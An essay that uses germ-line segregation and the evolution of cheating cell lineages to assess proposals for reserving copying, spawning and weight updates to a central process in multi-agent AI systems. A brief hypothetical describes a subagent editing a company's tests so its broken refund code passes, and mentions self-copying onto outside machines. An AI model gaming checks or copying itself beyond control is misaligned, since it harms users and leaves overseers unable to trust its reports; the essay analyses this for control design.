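# Germ–soma separation as a model for limiting copying and learning in AI subagents

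## Body cells, germ cells and AI subagents

The germ line consists of the cells whose descendants can become eggs, sperm or spores. The remaining body cells, such as muscle, skin and nerve cells, make up the soma, and in an animal they are much more numerous. Somatic cells may divide many times while the animal lives, but they normally leave no descendants in the next generation. A somatic cell that multiplies at the body's expense, as a cancer cell does, can kill the animal without passing anything on to the animal's offspring.

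Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build systems in which many software agents share one task, and any agent may act against the system's purpose. Some proposals for preventing this resemble a germ line, in that only a central process, not the working agents, could copy agents, start new ones or change their learned parameters. Whether such a rule would protect an AI collective as a germ line protects a body depends on what germ lines do in animals and on whether copying and learning in AI systems work enough like reproduction and heredity in cells.

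### Cell lineages and natural selection

A cell reproduces by dividing in two, and each daughter cell receives a copy of its DNA. A cell and all its descendants form a cell lineage. An animal that grows from one fertilised egg begins as a single lineage whose members carry the same genes, but cells make errors as they copy their DNA. A lasting change in the DNA is called a mutation, and a cell passes its mutations to its daughter cells. An adult body is therefore a collection of slightly different lineages. In *Multicellularity in animals*, a review of conflict inside animal bodies, Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) expect most of these mutations to harm the cell that carries them. Occasionally, however, a mutation benefits the cell and harms the animal.

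Natural selection explains why those occasional mutations matter. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, although he goes on to revise it. The conditions are:

- variation: individuals differ from one another;
- unequal reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates;
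- inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect how much they reproduce.

Lewontin pointed out that the same logic applies at every level of biological organisation, including the cells of one body. Suppose a mutation causes a skin cell to divide every day while its neighbour divides every two days. If no cells die, then after ten days the mutant has 1,024 descendants and the neighbour has 32. The two cells differ, their daughters inherit the difference, and the faster lineage leaves more cells. Somatic selection is this kind of competition among cell lineages inside one body during its lifetime.

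Biologists often call a lineage like the mutant one "selfish" or a "cheat". These words are shorthand, since a cell has no intentions. In the same shorthand, a part defects when it acts for its own gain at the expense of the whole, and what it gains is the payoff. For a cell, the payoff is extra descendants.

### Weismann's distinction

The German biologist August Weismann made the division between germ line and soma part of the theory of heredity. In an 1885 essay, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Germ-Plasm*, he argued that offspring inherit only the hereditary substance of the germ cells and nothing from the parent's other cells, the somatic cells. He named this substance the germ-plasm and developed the theory in an 1892 book. On this account, a parent who builds muscle through exercise does not have more muscular children as a result, because exercise changes somatic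 cells and those changes cannot reach the germ-plasm.

Later biologists simplified Weismann's view. *August Weismann on Germ-Plasm Variation* (Winther, 2001) shows that he thought outside conditions such as nutrition and temperature could directly alter the germ-plasm, and that offspring inherited these alterations. He even considered such conditions the ultimate source of all new hereditary variation. He denied only that offspring could inherit changes confined to the soma, which he said would produce "temporary non-hereditary variations". His germ-plasm was also a substance rather than a type of cell, a point Russell (1930) stresses. Russell adds that Galton, Jaeger and Nussbaum had already expressed the idea of a continuous germinal substance.

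In the present-day version of the idea, offspring cannot inherit mutations that occur in somatic cells once the germline is physically separate from the somatic lineages (Lanfear, 2018, *Do plants have a segregated germline?*). This combines the claim that a somatic cell leaves no descendants in the next generation with the claim that what happens to it does not change the hereditary material. The two are hard to separate in animals, because a mutation ordinarily passes only to descendants of the cell that carries it. But they are easy to separate in an AI system, because a developer can pass on what one agent learned without copying that agent, or copy an agent that has learned nothing.

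### Having a soma and segregating the germ line early

An animal can have a soma without setting its germ line apart early in life. Takeuchi and Kaneko (2025), in *Generalising the Central Dogma as a cross-hierarchical principle of biology*, give sponges as an example. Two types of sponge cell, archaeocytes and choanocytes, act as stem cells, which keep dividing and supply new cells of other types. They produce both body cells and gametes (eggs and sperm) throughout the sponge's life, so no separate lineage is reserved for reproduction. The body cells, which form the soma, cannot turn back into stem cells or make gametes.

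Early germ-line segregation is the stricter arrangement. The animal sets its germ line apart during development, so adult stem cells supply either germ line or soma but not both. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) uses this criterion to compare 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. The clearest test is to remove the germ-line cells and see whether the animal replaces them. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germ line aside after four cell divisions, and a worm that has had those cells removed develops normally but has no gametes. In adult *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, stem cells contribute to both germ line and soma. Researchers have done removal experiments in only a few species, so much of the classification rests on less direct evidence.

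A soma is widespread in animals, but the 2024 comparison found early segregation in only five groups: the volvocine green algae, the craniates (vertebrates and their closest relatives), the molluscs, the segmented worms, and the ecdysozoans (a branch that includes insects, crustaceans and roundworms). The 2022 review by Howe and colleagues gives a somewhat different list. It omits the segmented worms, some of which can develop a new germ line after reproducing by splitting, and adds arrow worms, rotifers and a little-known group of microscopic animals. Howe and colleagues warn that their list may change with more data.

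Some sources also state without qualification that most animals segregate their germ cells early. Lanfear reports this as the usual understanding, whereas Takeuchi and Kaneko write that early segregation occurs in only a few taxa. They probably differ because one view counts species and the other counts major branches of the animal family tree. Few major branches have early segregation, but one that does contains the arthropods, and *The dynamic evolution of panarthropod germ cell specification mechanisms* (Kao, Rivard and colleagues, 2026) describes arthropods and their near relatives as the most diverse clade of animals.

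"Early" also covers a wide range of times. Kao and colleagues reviewed embryological studies from 1860 onwards and sorted arthropods, velvet worms and tardigrades by the stage at which germ cells first become detectable. In some midges they appear at the third round of division, and in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* at the ninth. Other species form them around gastrulation, when part of the embryo moves inward to make its inner layers. In one cricket they become visible only after most segments of the abdomen have taken shape. Human embryos set their germ line apart several weeks after fertilisation. All of these stages can still count as early because they come long before the animal reproduces. Botanists have long held that plants segregate their germ line late, but Lanfear argues that the evidence for this is thin and that some plants may do it much earlier.

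When an animal separates its germ cells from its body cells determines how long a mutation in a dividing cell can still reach an egg or sperm. In *C. elegans*, this becomes impossible within a few divisions for lineages outside the germ line, while in *Hydra* it always remains possible for stem cells. The biologist Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that some animals separate their germ cells early because of conflict among cells.

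In *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos contrast two definitions of the germ line. The exclusive definition admits only lineages committed to making gametes, while the inclusive one admits any lineage able to pass genetic changes to the next generation. Under the inclusive definition, a *Hydra* stem cell belongs to the germ line, and the soma by definition passes on no genetic changes. Animals then differ in how many of their dividing cells still belong to the germ line, and for how long.

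### Models, instances and subagents

The AI systems in question run on neural networks, programs that use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs better at its tasks, and the trained network is called a model. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. They are stored in a file, and a computer that has loaded the file can run many copies of the model at once, each called an instance. Every instance has its own context, which is the text it works from: its instructions, the documents it has opened and whatever it has written so far. Developers call an instance an agent when it can also use tools, for example to edit files or run programs, and works through many steps towards a goal.

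An engineer moving a company's online shop from one payment provider to another might give the coding job to a single agent, the orchestrator. The orchestrator reads the existing code, divides the work into ten parts and starts ten more instances, its subagents, to do them. One rewrites the checkout page and another handles refunds. If all ten run the same model, they have identical weights, much as the cells of a young embryo have the same genes. Their contexts differ, so the refunds subagent may have no information about a problem that the checkout subagent has just found. Each subagent reports to the orchestrator, which assembles the results. The instances then stop, and their contexts are lost unless someone has arranged to save them.

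Several events in or after this job might look like reproduction or heredity. The refunds subagent might find its share too large and start an eleventh instance to help. This is spawning, and it is usually a request to a server that holds the model, because the subagent does not hold the weights itself. In self-copying, the subagent would duplicate its own weights or program so that the copy could run without the original, perhaps on a machine outside the company's control. A weight update is a lasting change to the weights through training, as when a developer uses records of the job to train the model's next version. The subagent might also leave a file of notes that agents on the next job read. Each of these can be an inheritance route, a path by which what one agent has become or learned shapes later agents.

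The analogy with cells is imperfect in one respect. A cell carries its own DNA and copies it when it divides, but a subagent can finish its task without access to the weights file, and its work ordinarily leaves that file unchanged.

Subagents can defect in roughly the sense that cells can. Suppose the refunds subagent cannot get its code to pass the company's automatic tests, so it edits the tests until they pass. It has reached its own goal, a passing result, but harmed the shop, which now mishandles refunds. An AI agent's payoff is harder to define than a cell's. It may be what selection among agents favours, what training rewards, or what the agent itself aims for.

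### The argument in four premises

The case for giving AI collectives something like a germ line runs as follows.

1. A cell lineage that cheats spreads if it thereby leaves more descendants.
2. A germ line ends this, because the soma leaves no descendants to the next generation.
3. Copying, spawning and weight updates are to a subagent what reproduction and heredity are to a cell.
4. Reserving copying, spawning and weight updates for a central process therefore removes a subagent's payoff for defecting.

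The central process might be the orchestrator, the pipeline that trains the model, or the developer.

The biological premises hold only if "spreads" means spreading from one generation of animals to the next. A germ line does nothing to stop the fast-dividing skin lineage from spreading through one body in ten days, but it does keep that lineage out of the next generation. Howe and colleagues make this point about cancer in their 2022 review, where they write that selection among tumour cells is brief and its results cannot accumulate over evolutionary time. The protection also depends on how completely germ cells are separated from body cells, and in *Hydra* a mutation in a stem cell can still reach offspring.

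Premise 3 is a comparison, and Lewontin's conditions offer a way to check whether it fits the ten subagents. The subagents vary in context and in the quality of their work. But if all ten stop when the job ends and nobody keeps anything, none of them has a successor to inherit its traits, so there is no natural selection among them for a ban on copying to remove. If the orchestrator instead starts more instances with the instructions that scored best, or the developer trains the next model on records of the subagents that passed their tests, there is inheritance, and some subagents pass on more than others. In both cases, though, the central process does the copying or the training, and it may carry forward the behaviour of a subagent that passed by editing the tests.

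The last premise requires an even stronger assumption, that a subagent can gain nothing except being copied, spawning others or shaping later weights. That is safe to assume for a cell, because biologists define the payoff as extra descendants. But the refunds subagent gained a passing result without leaving any descendants.

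## How a germ line removes the reward for cheating

The conflict theory of the germ line began with Leo Buss's criticism of the dominant evolutionary theory, which covered differences among individuals in a population but not differences among the cells of one individual. Biologists had left these out because, by Weismann's doctrine, they could not reach the germ line. Buss (1983), in *Evolution, development, and the units of selection*, argued that the doctrine does not apply to plants, fungi or protists (a loose group of mostly single-celled organisms), and that it was an unsupported assumption for 19 animal phyla (major branches). Wherever the doctrine fails, a mutation that helps one cell lineage outgrow another may also reach the next generation.

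Buss turned this into a general theory of development in his book *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). According to a reviewer in the *Quarterly Review of Biology*, the book set out to explain why animals almost always set a germ line apart, often die of cancer and seldom reproduce by budding or splitting, while plants are the opposite in all three respects. Buss attributed such patterns to conflict during development among genetically different cell lines. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* favours another explanation, but it summarises the theory's account of plants, in which rigid walls hold cells in place and so limit the damage a parasitic lineage can do. On this account, animals are more vulnerable because their cells lack such walls.

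In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues describe how conflict between cell lineages could produce a germ line. In an early animal where any cell could become a gamete, a mutation might make one lineage commit to producing gametes earlier than the rest. That lineage would then supply the offspring, which would inherit the early commitment. The mutation can spread as long as it has no harmful side effects and early segregation does not harm the animal too much. On this account, segregation began because it benefited one cell lineage. Once it was established, mutations that arose later in the soma could no longer spread in the same way.

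John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry later placed the origin of bodies in a longer series of "major transitions", in which units that once reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Howe and colleagues write that this approach has largely replaced Buss's arguments. The newer approach emphasises the single-cell bottleneck, which means that every new body grows from one cell. Germ-line segregation and the bottleneck both work against cheats, but at different points in the life cycle.

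### Selection within and between bodies

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that divides evolutionary change into a part due to selection between groups and a part due to change within them. Michod (2022), in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, uses it for cells in bodies. With bodies as the groups, it reads:

W̄ Δz̄ = Cov(Wₖ, zₖ) + E(Wₖ Δzₖ)

- k labels the bodies in the population.
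- zₖ is the share of cheater cells in body k at the start of its life. If the body starts as one cell, zₖ is either 0 or 1.
- Wₖ is the number of offspring that body k leaves, and W̄ is the average of this number over all bodies.
- z̄ is the average cheater share in the population, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next.
- Δzₖ is the cheater share among the gametes of body k minus the share with which that body started.
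- Cov is the covariance. It is negative if bodies with more cheater cells leave fewer offspring, and positive if they leave more.
- E is the average over all bodies.

The covariance is the between-body term, which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats as the formal definition of group selection. The average on the right is the within-body term, which weights the change inside each body by the number of offspring that body leaves.

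Early segregation affects the within-body term. The cheater share among the gametes can be altered by changes that occur before the animal sets its germ line aside, or in the germ line afterwards. Changes in the soma after segregation add zero to Δzₖ, however large they are.

Suppose a body has grown from one normal cell to 1,024 cells, and one of these is a mutant that divides faster than the rest. The ratio of mutant to normal cells is 1 to 1,023. If this ratio rises by 10% in each round of division, then after 30 rounds it is 1.1³⁰, or about 17.4, times as high. Mutant cells then make up about 1.7% of the body, up from about 0.1%.

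For simplicity, suppose that each cell carries one copy of every gene, as Michod assumes, and that one gamete is enough to start an offspring. If the gametes come from cells all over the body, 1.7% of them carry the mutation. If the animal set its germ line aside before the mutation arose in the soma, none of them do, though 1.7% of the body's cells are still mutant. If the germ line instead forms from a random sample of the 1,024 cells just after the mutation has arisen, on average 0.1% of the gametes carry it. Segregation then keeps the mutation's later growth in the soma, from 0.1% to 1.7%, from affecting the gametes, but it doesn't remove the mutation that was already there.

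A population of 100 bodies adds the between-body term. Ninety-nine start from a normal cell and leave two offspring each. One starts from a mutant cell, so it consists entirely of cheats and leaves only one offspring. In ten of the normal bodies, the mutation arises anew and reaches 1.7% of the gametes. The between-body covariance is −0.0099, because the all-cheat body reproduces less than the others. The within-body term is 10/100 × 2 × 0.0168, or about +0.0034. The two terms sum to −0.0065. Dividing that by the average of 1.99 offspring gives the change in the cheater share, which falls from 1% to about 0.67%.

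With early segregation, the within-body term is zero and the cheater share falls further, to about 0.50%. The difference is small because the mutation arose in only ten bodies. If it had arisen in all 99, the cheater share would rise to about 2.2% without segregation but still fall to 0.50% with it.

Michod warns that the equation's two terms do not always correspond to two causes. He uses an example from the biologist George Williams, in which fast and slow deer end up in different herds by chance. Herds with more fast deer do better, so the covariance is positive, although no deer affects any other. To separate this from a true group effect, Michod compares a cell's fitness in the group with its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have if it left. As groups of cells evolve into organisms, the counterfactual fitness falls towards zero, even while the fitness of the group stays high.

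### How a gene for a germ line could spread

The Price equation shows what segregation does to cheats, but a gene that causes segregation must itself spread through a population. Michod and Denis Roze modelled this with two genes. One determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. Cooperating cells increase the number of offspring the body leaves, while defecting cells replicate 1.1 times as fast as cooperators. At each division, a cooperating cell has a 0.3% chance of mutating into a defector, and defectors never mutate back. A variant of the other gene creates a separate germ line, which goes through only five rounds of division while the soma goes through 40.

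Through mutation alone, a cell has about an 11% chance of being a defector after 40 divisions and about a 1.5% chance after five. The loss of cooperators is much larger when defectors replicate faster. In bodies founded by cooperating cells, the cooperators' share falls by about 0.4 over a lifetime without a separate germ line, and by close to zero with one.

The germ-line variant spreads because bodies that carry it mostly pass on cooperating cells. The variant therefore tends to occur with cooperation, and bodies of cooperating cells leave more offspring. In Michod's simulation, the frequency of cooperation rises from near zero to over 0.90 within tens of generations. The heritability of fitness, a measure of how closely offspring resemble their parents in reproductive success, rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

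In Buss's theory, segregation spreads because a lineage that commits early wins a competition inside the body, whereas in Michod's model it spreads because the bodies that carry the variant do better. The model leaves open how much of the benefit comes from suppressing cheats, because a germ line that divides five times instead of 40 collects fewer mutations of every kind, including those that harm both the cell and the body. At the settings Michod used, faster replication by defectors causes most of the loss. But he calls the models heuristic devices, and they do not show that real animals faced such settings.

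The earliest possible segregation is not always best either. Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003) extended the model in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality* by varying how many cells the body sets aside and when. When they penalized the germ line for the number of germ cells produced, the best plan was to set aside a single cell at the first division and never let it divide again. When they penalized it for the number of somatic cells the body lost as a result, an intermediate time was best.

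The second result follows from how many cells the body has when it reserves one for the germ line. After the first division the body has two cells, so reserving one removes half of the future soma. After five rounds one cell is only a thirty-second of the body, but mutants have had longer to arise. The green alga *Volvox carteri*, which the same paper examines, finishes separating its germ line only after the ninth division.

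### Relatedness and the stake in the germ line

Denying descendants to somatic cells does not explain why selection should favour a cell that gives up reproduction and works for others. For that, biologists turn to Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much likelier than chance two individuals are to carry the same gene variant. It is 1 between clones and 0.5 between full siblings. According to *Price's equation made clear*, this approach and the division into between-group and within-group selection are two ways of describing the same process.

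Suppose a cell gives up two gametes by becoming part of the soma, and its work allows the germ line to make five more. If the germ cells are its clones, rb is 5, which exceeds the 2 gametes given up, and selection favours sterility. If relatedness is 0.25, rb is 1.25 and selection opposes sterility. If relatedness is zero, no benefit to the germ line is large enough.

Clonal cells can therefore compete without being in conflict. Howe and colleagues report that in fruit flies, higher-quality cells divide and replace their weaker neighbours as part of normal development. A weaker cell that dies this way loses no inclusive fitness, in Hamilton's sense, as long as the cell that replaces it carries the same genes and the body reproduces better as a result.

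Amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* live singly, then gather into a fruiting body in which some form a sterile stalk and others become spores. Relatedness among the gathered cells is high but not complete, averaging 0.98 in nature, so selection favours becoming stalk if the benefit to other cells exceeds the loss to the stalk cell by slightly more than 2%. Even so, some lineages contribute more than their share to the spores. When experimenters forced selection to act within the groups, lineages that contributed less to the stalk became more common. Under natural conditions, selection among groups removes these lineages.

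Average relatedness across all genes can also hide a conflict over one of them. A new mutation in a somatic cell is absent from the rest of the body, so the mutant's relatedness to the other cells at that gene is zero, even if every other gene is identical. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* applies this to tumours, where the mutations that drive growth are unrelated to the genes at the same positions in the gametes. In the worked example, the gene that makes the mutant divide faster therefore gains no copies when the germ line reproduces.

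Any restraint on the mutant's spread through the body must come from genes the body inherited. The germ line also carries these genes, so over many generations selection can favour variants that limit cheating, because bodies with those variants leave more offspring. Howe and colleagues give the example of tumour-suppressor genes, which limit the growth of abnormal cells.

### When a sterile cell serves an unrelated germ line

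Making a cell sterile removes its reproductive reward for cheating but does not give it a stake in the germ line. A sterile cell that worked for an unrelated germ line could not leave descendants by cheating, but its work would not help its own genes either. Its relatedness to the germ line (r) and the reproductive cost of helping (c) would both be zero, so Hamilton's rule would favour neither helping nor cheating, and selection would not remove a mutation that made the cell do its work badly.

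The closest case Howe and colleagues found in animals is *Botryllus*, a sea squirt that lives in colonies. Neighbouring colonies can fuse, and stem cells then travel between them in the blood. After fusion, some strains stop contributing to the soma and remain only in the stem cells and gonads. The other strain's somatic cells keep supporting the colony, including the parasitic strain's gametes. The sterility of these somatic cells doesn't prevent this, and may even help the parasite, because they keep working whichever strain's gametes benefit.

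These somatic cells keep working because their development evolved in colonies where the germ line was usually their own or closely related. Selection can still act on the host strain, since its own germ cells carry the same genes, and should favour colonies that do not fuse with unrelated ones. Many organisms that fuse have recognition systems that restrict fusion to relatives, but Howe and colleagues note that parasitic lineages occur in sea squirts despite these systems.

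The fungus *Neurospora*, whose individuals can also fuse, provides experimental evidence. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* reports that cooperation broke down easily when relatedness was low, because selection favoured cheats. The paper adds that such conditions are unlikely in the wild, because the fungus's recognition system lets only close relatives fuse and its single-celled stages give each clone a chance to grow alone.

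Social insects suggest that the stake can shrink once sterility is well established. In ants, according to Howe and colleagues, sterile workers evolved only in colonies whose queen mated with one male for life, which made a worker as closely related to her siblings as she would have been to her own offspring. In some ant species, queens later evolved to mate with several males, which lowered relatedness, but the sterile workers remained. A sterile worker cannot leave and found a colony of her own, so the cost of helping, c, is small, and even a low relatedness can satisfy Hamilton's rule, as long as it is above zero.

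The argument for restricting AI subagents relies only on denying them the ability to copy themselves, since a ban would not give them any stake in the success of the whole system.

### How a single-cell bottleneck exposes a cheat

Suppose an animal does not segregate its germ line early, so 1.7% of its gametes carry the cheating mutation from the worked example. If each offspring grows from one gamete, 1.7% of the offspring consist entirely of cheating cells and the rest contain none. The average share of cheating cells is still 1.7%, but all the variation is now between bodies.

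This removes the cheat's advantage. The mutant cells in the parent benefited from the work of the normal cells around them, but every cell in the offspring carries the mutation that harms the body, so there are no normal cells to exploit. If such a body leaves half as many offspring as a normal one, the cheater share falls to about 0.85% in the next generation, assuming the mutation does not arise again. Selection among the cells of each new body cannot begin until further mutations make them differ.

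Without a bottleneck, mutant cells can keep spreading from one generation of bodies to the next. Many animals reproduce by splitting or budding, and the piece that forms a new body may contain thousands of cells. Suppose the animal in the example divides in half, with the mutant cells spread evenly, and each half goes through another 30 rounds of division at the same 10% advantage. The mutant's share rises from 1.7% to about 23%, and to about 84% after another such lifetime. Selection between bodies can do little at first, because every body contains about the same share of mutants. If the shares were exactly equal, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero.

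Segregation and the bottleneck therefore protect against cheats in different ways. Segregation keeps somatic mutations out of the gametes, which reduces the within-body term. The bottleneck acts on mutations that have reached a gamete. A whole body grows from each mutant gamete, and selection between bodies removes the mutation only if such bodies leave fewer offspring. Neither mechanism lowers the proportion of mutant cells in the parent, which remains 1.7%.

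An animal can have a bottleneck without early segregation. When *Hydra* reproduces sexually, each offspring grows from a fertilised egg, even though *Hydra*'s adult stem cells supply the gametes.

*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* combines the two mechanisms in one model. Each new group starts from a single cell. With probability γ, this cell has the same genotype as the parent group's founder; otherwise, it is drawn at random from the whole parent group. γ ranges from 0 (no germ line) to 1 (a perfect germ line). In the worked example, a γ of 0.9 would reduce the share of offspring with the mutation from 1.7% to 0.17%. The model predicts that a germ line generally helps cooperation to evolve, because non-cooperating cells start fewer new groups.

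Howe and colleagues suggest that even rare bottlenecks may prevent conflict by making each new body clonal again. *Hydra*, for example, can produce new individuals by budding every few days and reproduce sexually only occasionally. The risk of conflict depends on how many cell divisions occur between bottlenecks.

The hardest case for the theory is a flatworm that seems to have no bottlenecks. Asexual strains of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which laboratories have kept for decades, reproduce only by splitting and, like *Hydra*, lack early segregation. Theory predicts that selfish lineages could build up in these worms, but Howe and colleagues report that the asexual strains seem to function as well as sexual ones. Asexual populations carry more mitochondrial diversity within each individual, which gives selection among cells more variation to act on. Researchers have not yet followed competing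 cell lineages in these worms long enough to learn whether cheats are rare, whether other controls hold them back, or whether they spread without obvious harm.

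## Whether suppressing cheats is why germ lines evolved

A trait can have a useful effect without having evolved because of it. Buss and Michod described how a germ line could spread because it suppresses cheats, but their accounts do not show that this happened in real animals. Biologists have also claimed, more broadly, that bodies with many kinds of cell became possible only once conflict among the cells was under control. If so, organisms that segregate their germ line early should be more complex than those that segregate it late.

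### Early segregation and the number of cell types

Howe and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024. They collected published counts of cells and cell types for 138 species whose cells cannot live alone, and searched the literature for how each species reproduces and when its germ line forms. They classified germ-line segregation as late rather than early if a species' adult stem cells supply both germ line and soma. Typical evidence for late segregation was an adult that regrew a lost germ line, or a fragment without gametes that developed new ones. They excluded species with no soma from the comparison of early and late segregation.

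The study also recorded whether each species always passes through a single-cell bottleneck. It treated the bottleneck as strict if the literature contained no report of the species budding, splitting or growing from broken pieces. This rule can misclassify species that split only rarely or that few biologists have studied.

Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so 40 vertebrates with early germ lines and many cell types are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Howe and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for similarity between close relatives, based on the evolutionary tree. For each comparison, the model gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the model is right, and a pMCMC value, which works much like an ordinary p-value. They counted a difference as significant if the interval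 excluded zero and pMCMC was below 0.05.

| Comparison | Outcome | Organisms | 95% interval | pMCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late against early germ line | Cell types | All | −0.84 to −0.11 | 0.012 |
| Late against early germ line | Cell types | Animals only | −1.03 to −0.13 | 0.018 |
| Late against early germ line | Cell types | All except animals | −0.66 to 1.1 | 0.669 |
| Late against early germ line | Number of cells | All | −4.81 to 4.45 | 0.933 |
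| Strict bottleneck against none | Cell types | All | −0.13 to 0.23 | 0.573 |
| Strict bottleneck against none | Number of cells | All | −0.83 to 3.68 | 0.197 |

The rows for cell types compare organisms with the same number of cells, because larger organisms tend to have more cell types. The model uses logarithms, so the interval in the first row means that organisms with late segregation have about 10% to 57% fewer cell types than organisms of the same size with early segregation. When Howe and colleagues left cell number out of the model, the association weakened and was no longer significant (pMCMC between 0.075 and 0.127).

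The association comes from animals. Outside animals, the only early germ lines in the data belong to the volvocine green algae, so the third row is weak evidence either way. Its wide interval includes most of the range found for animals. The algae still fit the theory poorly, because they evolved early segregation without becoming much more complex.

Animals do not provide many independent tests either. Howe and colleagues reconstructed the history of the trait and found that early segregation evolved once in animals and was then lost two or three times. They think the single origin partly reflects which species have cell counts available, since studies of more animals suggest several origins. In their reconstruction, early segregation came before the increase in cell types, as the theory requires. But with so few origins, some other feature unique to animals could explain the increase.

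The bottleneck results are harder to fit to the theory, which treats growth from one cell as a main defence against cheats. Howe and colleagues suggest that an occasional bottleneck may be enough, and that some bottlenecks are hidden. A plant's branch, for example, grows from one stem cell or a small group, so different mutations end up in different branches. Strict bottlenecks and early germ lines also tend to occur in the same organisms (estimated correlation 0.74), so a bottleneck might contribute to complexity indirectly by making early segregation more likely to evolve.

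Even if early segregation led to more cell types, it may have done so without suppressing conflict. A cell that must be able to produce both gametes and every tissue may be limited in how it can develop, so reserving a few cells for reproduction would free the others to specialise. Body form could also explain why late segregation and few cell types occur together. Plants and many colonial animals grow by repeating similar parts. Each part needs stem cells that can make everything, including gametes, and adding parts adds cells without adding cell types.

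Howe and colleagues propose two ways to test between these explanations. If conflict matters, groups with late segregation should carry more harmful mutations, since somatic mutations can enter their germ lines. If developmental freedom matters, genes that act early in development may evolve more slowly in those groups. The first test would not settle the question on its own, because a germ line that only protected gametes from mutation would produce the same pattern.

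The study coded all fungi as late, which needs revision because Thorén, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Early germline sequestration in a basidiomycete fungus*, found an early germ line in a mushroom that grows in rings. They collected mushrooms from different parts of the rings over seven years and sequenced their genomes. Fertile and sterile tissues had accumulated different mutations, which suggests that the lineage that will make spores is already separate in the underground threads from which the mushrooms grow. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Unexpected findings about the evolution of fungi*, the group does not yet know whether other fungi do the same.

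### Organisms that manage without early segregation

Late segregation is usual in the 2024 data, occurring in all the plants, red algae and brown algae, and in animals such as sponges and *Hydra*. If conflict among cells were a serious threat that only early segregation could contain, these organisms should be unstable, yet many are large, long-lived or both. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* makes this its main objection to the conflict theory.

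Buss replies that in plants, rigid cell walls confine a cheating lineage. This may explain why a plant survives having one, but the walls do not keep the mutation out of the gametes. Mutations in a plant's growing tips can spread as the plant grows and may eventually reach its reproductive cells, as Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos describe. Buss's reply also doesn't cover sponges or *Hydra*, which, as animals, have no cell walls.

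The ring-forming fungus poses the opposite problem for the conflict theory, because it has cell walls but still has an early germ line. The theory may have an answer. In many fungi, several nuclei share one continuous cytoplasm, and separate threads can fuse, so a selfish nucleus might travel where a walled plant cell could not. Nobody has shown that this is why the fungus segregates its germ line.

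A better defence of the theory is that early segregation is only one way to control cheats. Nedelcu and May (2022) write that a multicellular group has to limit both the genetic variation among its cells and the advantage that variant cells gain, and that biologists have proposed several mechanisms for doing so. *Hydra* goes through occasional bottlenecks. According to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*, plants reduce the number of cell divisions in the growing tips that form flowers, which gives mutations fewer chances to arise. Complex bodies can therefore last without early segregation, but conflict could still have favoured it in the lineages that have it. The theory would then need to explain why only those lineages evolved this control.

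The 2016 paper's second objection concerns how often cheats can arise. The single-cell bottleneck gives a new selfish mutation only one lifetime in which to exploit normal cells. The paper concludes that such brief competition could produce a germ line only under narrow conditions, if at all. Michod's simulation did produce one, but it used assumed values for how often cheats arise and how fast they replicate. The strength of the objection depends on what those values are in real animals.

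### Selection for good mitochondria

The rival explanation in the 2016 paper by Radzvilavicius and colleagues begins with mitochondria, the structures that supply most of an animal cell's energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and offspring usually inherit them only from the mother. Before a cell divides, its mitochondria double in number, and each daughter cell receives a random half.

Suppose a cell has 50 mitochondria, ten of them damaged. They double to 100, of which 20 are damaged, and one daughter cell might receive seven damaged mitochondria while the other receives 13. By the paper's formula, if no new mutations occur, the damaged share still averages 20%, but its standard deviation among cells grows from about 7 percentage points after three divisions to about 12 after ten. Gametes that form later therefore differ more from one another. More of them have very few damaged mitochondria,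 and selection can remove offspring that inherited many.

Late gametes also have a disadvantage, since every round of copying can introduce new errors. Early segregation reduces the number of rounds, but the gametes then differ less, so selection has less variation to act on. Background damage, for example from ultraviolet light, builds up whether or not a cell divides, so setting cells aside early does not prevent it.

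The model measures the fitness of a cell with m damaged mitochondria out of M as

ω = 1 − (m/M)²

A cell with 20% damaged mitochondria has a fitness of 0.96, and one with 80% has a fitness of 0.36. A tissue's fitness is the average of its cells' fitness, and the organism's fitness equals that of its least fit tissue.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated 500 organisms that made gametes after ten cell divisions, and gave 5% of the gene copies a variant that set a germ cell aside after three. They ran each setting at least 1,000 times, until the variant had either taken over or disappeared. A variant with no effect would take over in 5% of runs, so a higher figure meant that selection favoured early segregation. The simulations varied five things:

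- Copying errors: early segregation spread when these were frequent compared with background damage.
- Background damage: late gametes did better when this was the main source of mutations.
- Tissues: increasing their number from one to eight made early segregation less likely to spread.
- Mitochondria per cell: an increase to 200 made little difference.
- Egg size: large eggs packed with mitochondria worked against early segregation, because they kept the first cells of the embryo alike. Extra cell divisions within the germ line restored the missing variation.

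No cell in this model cheats, so an early germ line can evolve without conflict, at least in principle. Having more tissues did not favour early segregation in the model, but the paper argues that once a germ line existed, it allowed tissues to become more specialised. This explanation fits the order of events in the 2024 comparison as well as the conflict theory does.

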